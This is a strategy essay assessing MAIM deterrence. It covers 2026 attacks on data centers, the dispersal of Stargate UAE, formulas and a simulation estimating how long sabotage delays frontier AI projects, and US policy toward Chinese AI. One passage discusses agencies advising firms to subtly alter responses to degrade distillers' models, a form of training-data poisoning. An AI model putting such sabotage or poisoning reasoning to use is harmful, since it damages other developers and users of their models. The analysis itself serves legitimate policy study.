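In early April, Iran claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai. The emirate's media office called the claim "fake news", then confirmed a day later that the authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by two professors at the US Naval War College, lists the site as damaged. By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers between them, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. The count includes the one that American forces struck in Iran in response to Iran's attacks.

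Iran gave two reasons for its July attack on the Amazon site in Bahrain. CNN reported Iran's claim that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) that Iran said it was retaliating for American strikes on the construction site of an Iranian nuclear power plant. The reasons are compatible, and both concern the war.

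The March strikes on AWS seem to have been the first on a major public cloud. Many accounts describe them as the first deliberate attack on data centers, but Fazal Ali, a newspaper columnist, mentions a Ukrainian drone strike in February 2026 on a data center in Russian-occupied Prymorsk.

Russia and Ukraine stepped up their attacks in the autumn. Nhamo (2026) reports in *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* that Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September. Moscow said the sites handled intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, but gave no evidence. On 8 October a drone set fire to a data center in the Russian town of Sasovo that belonged to Yandex, the country's largest internet company. Yandex said the site had stopped operating entirely, and the outage affected the company's cloud storage and document services. President Volodymyr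 Zelenskyy said only that Ukraine "always responds in kind". The data center occupied part of a machine-tool factory, so Ukraine may have been aiming at the factory.

A Ukrainian attack also shut down a Yandex site in Vladimir, a case discussed in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (OBrien, 2026). Of the 2026 attacks, those on Yandex came closest to hitting an AI developer's own project, because the company trains language models. But its models are well behind the frontier, and Nhamo describes the loss of ordinary online services, not of training. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) treats the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war that threatens both AI and the services people rely on most.

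In both wars, one side attacked data centers and the other retaliated by doing the same, even though each had data centers of its own to lose. Governments already at war may have little reason to worry about losing a data center, so these attacks don't necessarily refute MAIM's claim that mutual vulnerability restrains governments, but they can't support it either.

OBrien expects attacks on data centers in conflicts short of war as well. If he is right, future events will resemble what MAIM describes more closely than those of 2026 did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* noted in 2025 that even past sabotage had mostly taken place in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Every physical attack described here also took place in wartime.

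### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran came closest to threatening a frontier project in April 2026, when it targeted Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest of its kind outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project, and its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

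According to The Next Web (2026), an IRGC general released a video on 3 April that began with a blurred satellite view of the desert and switched to sharp night-vision footage of the campus. The caption claimed that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, "though hidden by Google". The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the map in the video was right and that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

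The video included much of what MAIM's proponents want in a warning. Iran named a facility, proved that it could find the site, and said what would provoke an attack. But Iran threatened to attack if the United States struck its civilian infrastructure, so stopping work on the campus would not have met its demand. Iran was threatening an AI project to deter American strikes, the reverse of Hendrycks and colleagues' suggestion that states might threaten assets unrelated to AI to stop an AI project.

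The UAE kept building and looked for ways to make the project harder to destroy. Four of six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters in September said the single campus of 26 square kilometres would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Three of the six said the redesign included interceptors and electronic jamming equipment to stop drones and missiles. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would stay where it was, with some added protection.

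Reuters couldn't establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how much the changes would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security and resilience. OpenAI also reported good progress. In November it signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

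The danger of attack therefore seems to have changed the project's design without reducing its ambition. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on that danger to discourage the project itself. The UAE's plans are more modest than the deeply buried supercomputer that Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed as impractical. They only have to increase the number of successful strikes an attacker would need. If the Emiratis split five gigawatts equally among ten sites, destroying one would remove a tenth of the capacity.

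Spreading computing power across many sites makes large training runs less efficient, but that matters less for Stargate UAE than it would for an intelligence recursion. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described the project's first phase mainly as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to advanced models, which scattered sites can do well.

### Remote siting

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build large data centers far from cities, as with nuclear missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger the population. American companies are partly doing this already, but to save money. According to *Data Center Warfare*, they plan to build 67% of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. One Montana project would use 7.2 gigawatts, and a proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. There are important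 exceptions, such as Colossus 2, the largest American AI site, which is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

Huawei's Horinger campus and the other leading Chinese sites are in Inner Mongolia, several hundred kilometres from the crowded coast. That is remote by Chinese standards, although Horinger is part of the municipality of Hohhot, which has more than three million people.

Stargate UAE fits the advice worst. It is on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, near an air base that Iran has repeatedly had reason to attack. A missile meant for the base could hit the campus by mistake, and the United States could mistake a strike on the campus for an attack on its troops. MAIM depends on the victim understanding which activity an attack was meant to stop, and that is much harder when the target is next to a military base.

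Building data centers far from cities protects people from an explosion but not from the loss of services. The strikes on AWS interrupted banking and payments for customers who lived far from the damaged buildings. Nhamo points out that one data center can serve a bank, a ministry and a military logistics unit, and that an attacker never has to prove which of them justified the strike. Sabotage of a mixed-use campus in Montana could cut off services in New York, and the American government might respond to that harm regardless of what the attacker intended.

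Remote land has also encouraged companies to build very large sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips at a single site by late 2028, about five times as many as at Abilene in late 2026. Under MAIM, a site this conspicuous should add to stability because rivals could find and disable it. Its owners are taking that risk for commercial reasons, and there is no sign that they intend the site's vulnerability to reassure China.

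### A mutual understanding not to harden

Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to reach "formal understandings" not to fortify their data centers, since even a rumour of it could make one side fear that the other was about to seek dominance. Neither the United States nor China has announced such an understanding. Reuters mentions data centers in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. These have not caused an international crisis, perhaps because nobody thinks they hold frontier projects.

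After the Gulf strikes, Daniel Benaim, who dealt with the Arabian Peninsula at the State Department under President Biden, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary". Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy for Biden's National Security Council, said that building further in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". Both wanted to protect expensive buildings from a hostile neighbour, and neither was discussing a race to superintelligence. MAIM gives the owner of such a building no reason to leave it exposed.

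American data centers have little protection of their own. In *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (Axios, 2026), experts said that earlier drone scares had revealed how few countermeasures were in place, and that the Pentagon had little spare computing capacity to replace what an attack destroyed. In late 2025, companies were building or planning nearly 3,000 more data centers in the United States.

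Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, warned in its April 2025 assessment, *America's Superintelligence Project*, that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American data centers for months. OpenAI replied that the claims about its own security appeared outdated. The 2026 Gulf strikes make Gladstone's general warning more believable, but it remains untested because no one has attacked a comparable site on American soil.

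Owners may harden their sites for financial reasons. CNN reported that insurance for data centers was becoming much more expensive and sometimes unavailable. Philip Wray, who oversees property cover at the insurer MSIG USA, described data centers as giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and doubted that owners could do much to protect them. This describes the buildings fairly but leaves out dispersal and air defence, which are central to the Emirati plans.

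For now, American and Chinese sites are protected mainly by being in nuclear-armed countries. *Data Center Warfare* predicts that this will protect them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Iran could hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf without attacking American territory, using drones that could not have reached the United States. To hit a data center in the United States, China would have to fire long-range missiles or organise an attack from inside the country, and either would carry a much greater risk of war. The Gulf sites were therefore far easier to attack than a campus in Texas would be, even if the buildings are equally fragile.

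An agreement between the United States and China not to harden data centers would also have to hold when either country faced threats from other states, because interceptors bought to stop Iranian drones would offer some protection against a Chinese attack. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defence, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as their model, ran into this problem. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, saying it needed protection from terrorists and smaller hostile states.

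## How long sabotage would delay a frontier project

A developer that loses a data center still has its researchers, its algorithms and usually saved copies of its models. It can continue working on its remaining machines, and its methods keep improving while it waits for replacements. The threat of an attack therefore deters only if the damage would delay the project long enough to matter, a threshold Delaney sets at six months.

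### A simple estimate

A project's effective compute is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose efficiency improves g-fold a year and an attack destroys a fraction f of the project's compute. If nobody rebuilds anything, effective compute after t years is (1 − f)gᵗ times its level before the attack. The project is back where it started when that product equals 1, which gives

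t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g.

With g = 6, losing half the compute would delay a project by about 4.6 months, and losing 90% would delay it by about 1.3 years. An attacker would have to destroy about 59% of the compute to cause a six-month delay. Small losses would barely delay a whole country. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 3% of China's computing power, by the lower of ChinaTalk's two estimates, so losing it would delay China by less than a week. A company that trained its models only there could face a much longer delay.

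Other rough estimates are close to the 1.3 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies voluntarily limit research on new capabilities to 15% of their compute from January 2027, which they estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company in their illustrative example starts at 64%, and the formula gives about ten months for a cut from there to 15%.

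### How fast algorithms improve

The value g = 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared small and large models that a developer had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

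Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate algorithmic progress separately for only three families of models, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The estimates were 4×, 5× and 20× a year, with confidence intervals that together run from 1× to 50×. At 1×, algorithms don't improve, and a sabotaged project never recovers without new chips. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×.

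MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16× to 60× per year for algorithmic progress, much higher than the figure of about 3× in earlier work on 2012 to 2023. The higher range describes how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay from losing half the compute | Delay from losing 90% |
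|---|---:|---:|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16× | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60× | 2 months | 7 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later developers could easily match these models with less. This matters for sabotage because a leading developer would already have efficient methods when attacked, so it would probably recover more slowly than the 60× figure implies.

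### When research needs the lost compute

Researchers would probably work more slowly after losing most of their machines, because they need compute to test new ideas. The simple formula leaves out this slowdown. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counts the ability to run such experiments among the main advantages of a country with plenty of compute (CNAS 2025).

Suppose instead that the speed of research falls to (1 − f)ᵝ of its former level, where β measures how strongly research depends on compute. The recovery time becomes

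t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ((1 − f)ᵝ × ln g).

With g = 6, the results are:

| Effect of the loss on research | Recovery after losing half | Recovery after losing 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (β = 0) | 4.6 months | 1.3 years |
| Research slows with the square root of compute (β = 0.5) | 6.6 months | 4.1 years |
| Research slows in proportion to compute (β = 1) | 9.3 months | 12.9 years |

The estimated delay varies across the rows by a factor of two if an attack destroys half the compute, and by a factor of ten if it destroys 90%. In the 90% case, the longest delay would amount to stopping the project. Even after recovering its old effective compute, the project would improve more slowly than before the attack, so it would fall further behind an undamaged rival. Nobody has measured β well enough to say which row is right.

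Algorithmic efficiency may also improve more slowly at a smaller scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some algorithms help only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a company's new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones if it also triples its training compute, but only 2.5 times as efficient if it doesn't. Davidson expects the effect to be small for a company whose compute stays level. It would be larger for a company that had just lost most of its machines.

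AI systems that do research make β harder to estimate, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

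If algorithms were improving twice as fast too, g would be 36 instead of 6, and every delay listed for g = 6 in both tables would halve. But a developer whose researchers are mostly AI systems loses part of its workforce when it loses chips, which pushes β towards 1. In a full intelligence recursion, destroying 90% of the compute would leave about a tenth as many AI researchers running at once. Sabotage could therefore do the most damage during such a recursion, which is what MAIM is most meant to deter, provided the attacker could destroy nearly all the compute and keep the developer from replacing it.

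### Replacing the chips

A growing developer expects to buy more chips than it already has. The power of OpenAI's computing fleet, for example, roughly tripled each year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. A developer growing at that rate adds twice its present compute within a year. If an attack destroyed 90% of its machines but the new ones still arrived on time, it would have 70% of the compute it had planned for the end of the year:

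(0.1 + 2) / 3 = 0.7.

With g = 6 and research at full speed, the project would regain its previous effective compute in about four months instead of 15. By the end of the year, it would be just over a month behind schedule.

That is optimistic, since new chips need buildings, power and cooling, which an attack on a data center also destroys. Amazon was still replacing damaged infrastructure in the Gulf more than six months after the March 2026 strikes. But the calculation shows why a single attack on existing machines achieves so little against a developer that can keep buying chips.

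An attacker can cause a longer delay by stopping the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for "months or years". The claim is plausible because at most about ten plants make and package the most advanced AI chips, and most of the important ones are in Taiwan. Stopping production cuts off the chips a developer has not yet received, which make up most of the compute a fast-growing project will ever use.

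The United States can restrict China's access to chips through export rules and pressure on foreign data center owners, without attacking anything. China has no equally strong peaceful way to cut off American developers. It could blockade Taiwan or attack the chip factories there, but its own companies would also lose chips that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad.

### A simulation of strikes

One simulation of physical attacks on American and Chinese AI hardware combines these effects. Its creator set a level of effective compute at which a country would reach superintelligence, then projected when each country would get there with and without an attack. The inputs include Dean's forecast of worldwide compute, Epoch AI's data on chip distribution, and a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Larsen and Dean's proposal. In that model, extra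 compute speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, so an attack slows research as well as training. The simulation assumes that the United States partly cuts off China's access to smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, leaving China with 9% of the world's compute at the time of the attack, less than its recent share.

Extensive attacks produce a delay of very roughly one to five years. The answer depends mainly on what the attacker hits:

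- Destroying 50% to 90% of existing compute has little effect, because new chips soon replace the old ones.
- Destroying chip factories produces a maximum delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early. Later on, the developer already has most of the chips it needs.
- Hitting data centers and factories together doesn't raise the maximum by much, but the attack stays effective for longer.
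- Destroying 90% of the compute, and then 90% of all new compute every month, works best. It also amounts to a continuing war.

An early attack has to hit fewer targets and does more damage, but a government would have little evidence at that stage that its rival was close to superintelligence. If the government waits until the last year, no attack in the simulation delays the rival by more than three years, and the attacker would still have to hit several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country.

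The estimated delay also depends heavily on how the victim's government responds. In one version, the government takes control of the surviving compute and gives the leading company 90% of it, along with 90% of all later chips. The company stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This almost cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories. After some attacks on factories alone, the leading company reaches superintelligence sooner than it would have in peacetime.

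Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's compute and uses 63% of it for research, the pre-attack share implied by the simulation. Its research then uses about 16% of the national total. After an attack and a government takeover, the company has 90% of whatever compute survives. The attacker would have to destroy more than about 82% of the country's compute to leave the company with less for research than it had before.

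Some of these assumptions favour the victim. Moving a project onto other companies' chips takes engineering work, and scattered sites are inefficient for large training runs. The simulation also assumes that the country keeps to its building plans despite the attacks. Private investors might refuse to pay for data centers that a foreign power was bombing, though the government could pay instead. The simulation covers only attacks on hardware, leaving out killing researchers, cutting power supplies and tampering with software, any of which could add to the delay.

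### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggests that attacks on data centers would cause shorter delays. The 6× estimate of efficiency gains is twice the earlier estimate of 3×, and METR's findings suggest that progress at one leading company had sped up further. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. If that is right, a developer that received no new chips but could still research at full speed would progress at more than half its normal pace.

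Growth in the chip supply also makes attacking data centers less worthwhile. The Institute for Progress expected China's computing power to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. If China lost half its computing power at the start of such a year but received all the new chips, it would finish with about 74% of the planned total. However, much of China's supply comes from abroad or depends on smuggling, so Washington could disrupt China's recovery more easily than Beijing could disrupt an American one.

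The Emirati plan to split up Stargate UAE would reduce the loss from any one strike, but American companies are building larger single sites, such as the Stargate campus in New Mexico. A developer that depended on one of these sites could lose much more of its compute in a single attack than it could have in 2025, even if the country as a whole had plenty left.

Automated research is the main reason to expect longer delays from sabotage, because it makes progress depend more on chips. If a developer lost one site or a quarter of its compute, faster progress would probably outweigh this dependence, so the delay from such a loss has probably become shorter. The dependence on chips could matter more if the developer lost nearly all its compute. No attack from 2024 to 2026 tested either case, because none destroyed a leading developer's training hardware.

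### Whether the penalty is large enough

Even the threat of a long delay may not persuade a government to stop developing AI. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued that stopping would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", since the state loses its program either way. If they are right, a government may as well continue and risk an attack.

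The argument is easier to assess with some symbols. Let V be the value a government expects from building superintelligence, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and K the extra harm from being sabotaged compared with stopping voluntarily. Trying is better than stopping when

(1 − p)V > pK.

If a government loses nothing when its project is sabotaged (K = 0), as the RAND argument implies, it should attempt the project whenever sabotage is less than certain to succeed. If sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding (p = 0.9), the threat deters the government only if K is at least a ninth of V, the value it gains if the project succeeds.

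K is actually above zero. A country whose data centers burn down can no longer use them to serve customers, as it could if it had only stopped frontier research. It also loses billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and some people may die. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide its survival might set V so high that a ninth of V exceeds all those losses. The problem is worse for MAIM because the delay is limited. A project that loses two years may still succeed afterwards, so p, the chance that sabotage stops the project for good, could be quite low.

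The delay could still decide a close race by letting a rival finish first. That helps an attacker only if it has a strong project of its own. Russia has no such project, so slowing the United States down could just let China win.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND objection and reply that threats of sabotage can be useful even if the threatened state keeps going. They would tie the most severe threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, to give that state a reason to choose safer ones. The state would also have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it hardened its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn that it was determined to win and could justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would race at all costs once it expected this response.

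The reply's most persuasive point is about safer methods. A developer may give up one technique much more readily than its whole program, so a smaller penalty could be enough to deter it. But the threat works only if the developer thinks its rival can tell a recursion from ordinary research, and outsiders in 2026 could not do that by looking at data centers.

The need to protect against sabotage is a weaker form of restraint. If protection took up a fifth of a developer's compute, the simple formula gives a delay of about six weeks, far below Delaney's six months. The protection would also reduce the damage from a later attack, so the threat of sabotage would have made the project a little slower but much harder to stop.

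### If only missiles would work

*Against racing to AGI* warns that rivals might be left with only missiles, which assumes that milder forms of sabotage will stop working. A leading project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, and better surveillance could catch insiders who sabotage it. Rivals that did turn to missiles might fire at the wrong site, because a project with something to hide would make its most advanced work hard to locate.

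By late 2026, stronger cyber defence had not removed the risk of intrusion. Hackers were using AI too, and suspected Chinese hackers had reached sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. But getting into a network is much easier than causing a long delay. *Against racing to AGI* itself points out that countries with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, targeted damage, even in wartime.

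The time and compute needed to repeat a training run support that doubt. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes a few months and only a small part of a leading developer's compute. If hackers secretly ruined one, the company would lose at most a few months, and less if it noticed early or had a good saved copy. A six-month delay would require repeated sabotage, or tampering subtle enough to mislead researchers for a long time. Cyberattacks alone may therefore already be too weak to deter a determined state, even if defences don't improve.

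The claim that only missiles would remain is too strong for the United States, which could still restrict China's chip supply without force. It fits China better, because if Beijing could no longer get into American AI projects through hackers or insiders, nearly every remaining way to cause a long delay would involve force against the United States or Taiwan.

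## How the US government described and treated Chinese AI

The United States can slow Chinese AI by withholding chips, so it has less need than China to consider sabotage. Whether it would ever go further depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think Chinese AI is. What they say in public falls on a scale of four steps:

- Competitor: the United States wants to stay ahead of Chinese AI.
- Security risk: Chinese AI, or the way Chinese companies build it, could do harm that the government wants to limit.
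- Unacceptable threat: the government cannot let a Chinese project succeed.
- Threat warranting attack: the government would sabotage or destroy a Chinese project to stop it.

MAIM assumes that governments would see a rival close to superintelligence as an unacceptable threat. To deter that rival openly, a government would also have to say that it might attack. Such a statement would mean more from a president than from an advisory commission, because only the president can order an attack.

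### Statements about competition

President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* in October 2024, setting policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. He warned that without quick action the country "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", and that ceding its technological edge would "greatly harm American national security". The memorandum doesn't name China, but a senior official did when presenting it to reporters, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. Analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought it showed a desire to cement the American lead and a "fear of strategic surprise".

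Biden's remedies were mostly domestic, including easier visas for foreign scientists, faster permits for data centers and better protection against spies. He also gave the intelligence agencies and several departments 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the "most plausible avenues" by which foreigners could disrupt or compromise them. This order was closer to MAIM's subject. It meant that American officials were studying sabotage before Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper, though as a threat to the United States.

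Biden also ordered tests of whether AI models could automate the development of other dangerous models, an ability close to an intelligence recursion. The public text treats this as a safety problem for developers who cooperate with the American government. It doesn't say what to do if a Chinese laboratory developed that ability first. A classified annex covers "countering adversary use of AI". The word "use" suggests weapons and intelligence operations more than research, but outsiders can't check what the annex covers.

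In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues later used this proposal as their test case. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that it was the first of 32 recommendations. The commission only advises Congress, so its proposal was not government policy. Axios (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China. But a plan to reach AGI first doesn't prevent China from reaching it second, so commissioners who thought a Chinese AGI intolerable would also have needed a plan to stop it.

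President Trump also spoke mainly of competition. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March the intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment that China wanted to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, described a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries and gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects. Espionage is the lowest step on MAIM's escalation ladder, but a government would want such intelligence in any technological race.

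Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. The name is weak evidence that the White House had accepted the argument about superintelligence, because Trump has been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", as the Associated Press explained in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the technology, in Trump's words, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). This is again the language of competition, and the mandate doesn't mention China.

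The task force looks like a body for managing AI at home, though its membership would also allow it to consider a foreign threat. The heads of the government's consumer protection and personnel agencies belong to it, and Trump said it would consult consumers and religious organisations. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

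Trump's remarks about the dangers of AI changed during the autumn. In September, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". By early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "robust regulation". If a president considers the loss of control over AI a hoax, his only remaining reason to sabotage a rival's project is fear of the rival's dominance. Trump cited the risk of falling behind China as a reason to limit regulation at home, but he didn't propose stopping China's progress in any of these remarks.

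### Statements about security risks

American agencies used harsher language about how Chinese companies build their models. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The agencies alleged that the six companies had collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies hid their involvement by using resellers and shared subscriptions. The agencies also called distillation the core of China's AI development strategy.

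The agencies thought the distillation had "likely" happened with the Chinese government's awareness, a weaker charge than saying Beijing directed it. They described the harm as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". In both statements, they treated distillation as a security risk. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations as smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

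The advisory contains at least one error. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, and the agencies may have meant the updates, but the period they gave would still be wrong. The mistake doesn't disprove the broader allegation, but it gives some reason to doubt that these agencies follow Chinese AI development as closely as MAIM would require.

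The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This comes close to sabotage, because a Chinese developer that trained on the altered answers without noticing would get a weaker model, as it would if a saboteur had tampered with its training data.

How close this comes to a maiming attack depends on the alteration. Leaving out the model's reasoning only denies the copier a benefit, but planting mistakes in the answers could make the copier's model worse than if it had copied nothing, which would fit Hendrycks and colleagues' description of covert sabotage. The agencies' stated aim was to "attenuate the payoffs" of distillation, which suggests the milder version. American companies would also be altering answers on their own servers, and a Chinese developer could avoid the harm by not copying them. Still, three government agencies publicly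 recommended secretly reducing the quality of a rival's training data.

The State Department told diplomats to raise concerns with foreign governments about "adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models, according to a cable described by TechRadar. "Adversaries" is a stronger word than Biden's "competitors", but the instruction was to talk to other governments about copying.

### Whether anyone called Chinese AI intolerable

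Vice President JD Vance came closer than most senior officials to the view of Chinese AI that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he worried that if the United States paused AI development and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. No government could accept that outcome, but Vance raised it to explain why the United States might be unable to pause. His answer was to keep developing AI, which a government that had never considered sabotage would also do.

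Some testimony to Congress sounds more like MAIM. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese methods of stealing and subverting American AI were "inherently escalatory", and that the government must "preemptively address these threats". He was referring to theft, espionage and distillation, so addressing them early could just mean protecting American laboratories better. Mahmood was also speaking as a witness and had no authority to state American policy.

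The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy committed it to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile hackers before they reach American networks. The military units that do this could presumably also attack a Chinese training cluster, but the public version of the strategy is about foreign hacking, and extending it to a foreign company's research would be a large change in policy.

The US government did not say in any of these public statements that it would attack a Chinese AI project. This is weak evidence about secret plans, because a government preparing covert sabotage would have good reason not to mention it. It is better evidence about deterrence, because a Chinese leader reading these documents would learn that the United States wanted to win, disliked copying and might restrict chips, but not that any particular kind of AI research could bring an attack.

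### How export controls slow a rival

The United States has deliberately held back Chinese AI mainly through export controls. A company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send a controlled chip to China, and BIS can refuse the licence or limit the number of chips. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and the machines that Chinese factories would need to make their own chips.

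Controls are much easier for a government to choose than sabotage because they destroy nothing, kill nobody, and can be relaxed later. They also avoid much of MAIM's visibility problem, because officials can limit a rival's computing power without knowing how good its models are or whether it has started an intelligence recursion.

The simple formula used for attacks on data centers gives a rough idea of the delay. If new controls cut off the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, China would lose about 22% of its computing power, by the Institute for Progress's estimate of the total. With algorithms becoming six times as efficient each year, that would set it back by

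ln(1/0.78) / ln 6 ≈ 0.14 years,

or about seven weeks. The delay would be about nine weeks if research slowed in proportion to the lost computing power.

Controls can have a larger effect when they last for years. By the same formula, China would need 13 months of algorithmic progress to make up for its sevenfold shortage of computing power. Nobody knows how much of the shortage comes from the controls, since American companies also had more money to spend. Chinese models were only two to seven months behind in late 2026, perhaps partly because of distillation. Even so, years of restricted supply may have delayed China more than destroying any one of its data centers would.

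### Chip sales from 2025 to 2026

If American leaders thought Chinese AI intolerable, one would expect them to tighten these controls steadily. They changed direction several times instead.

| Date | Decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's government limits chip exports to most of the world, partly to prevent resale to China | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump's government requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China | Tighter |
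| May 2025 | It drops Biden's worldwide limits | Looser |
| August 2025 | It begins to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | Tighter |

The December 2025 decision was the largest concession. The H200 can do more than six times as many operations per second as the H20. It is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so a Chinese developer could use it to train a frontier model. Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the deal.

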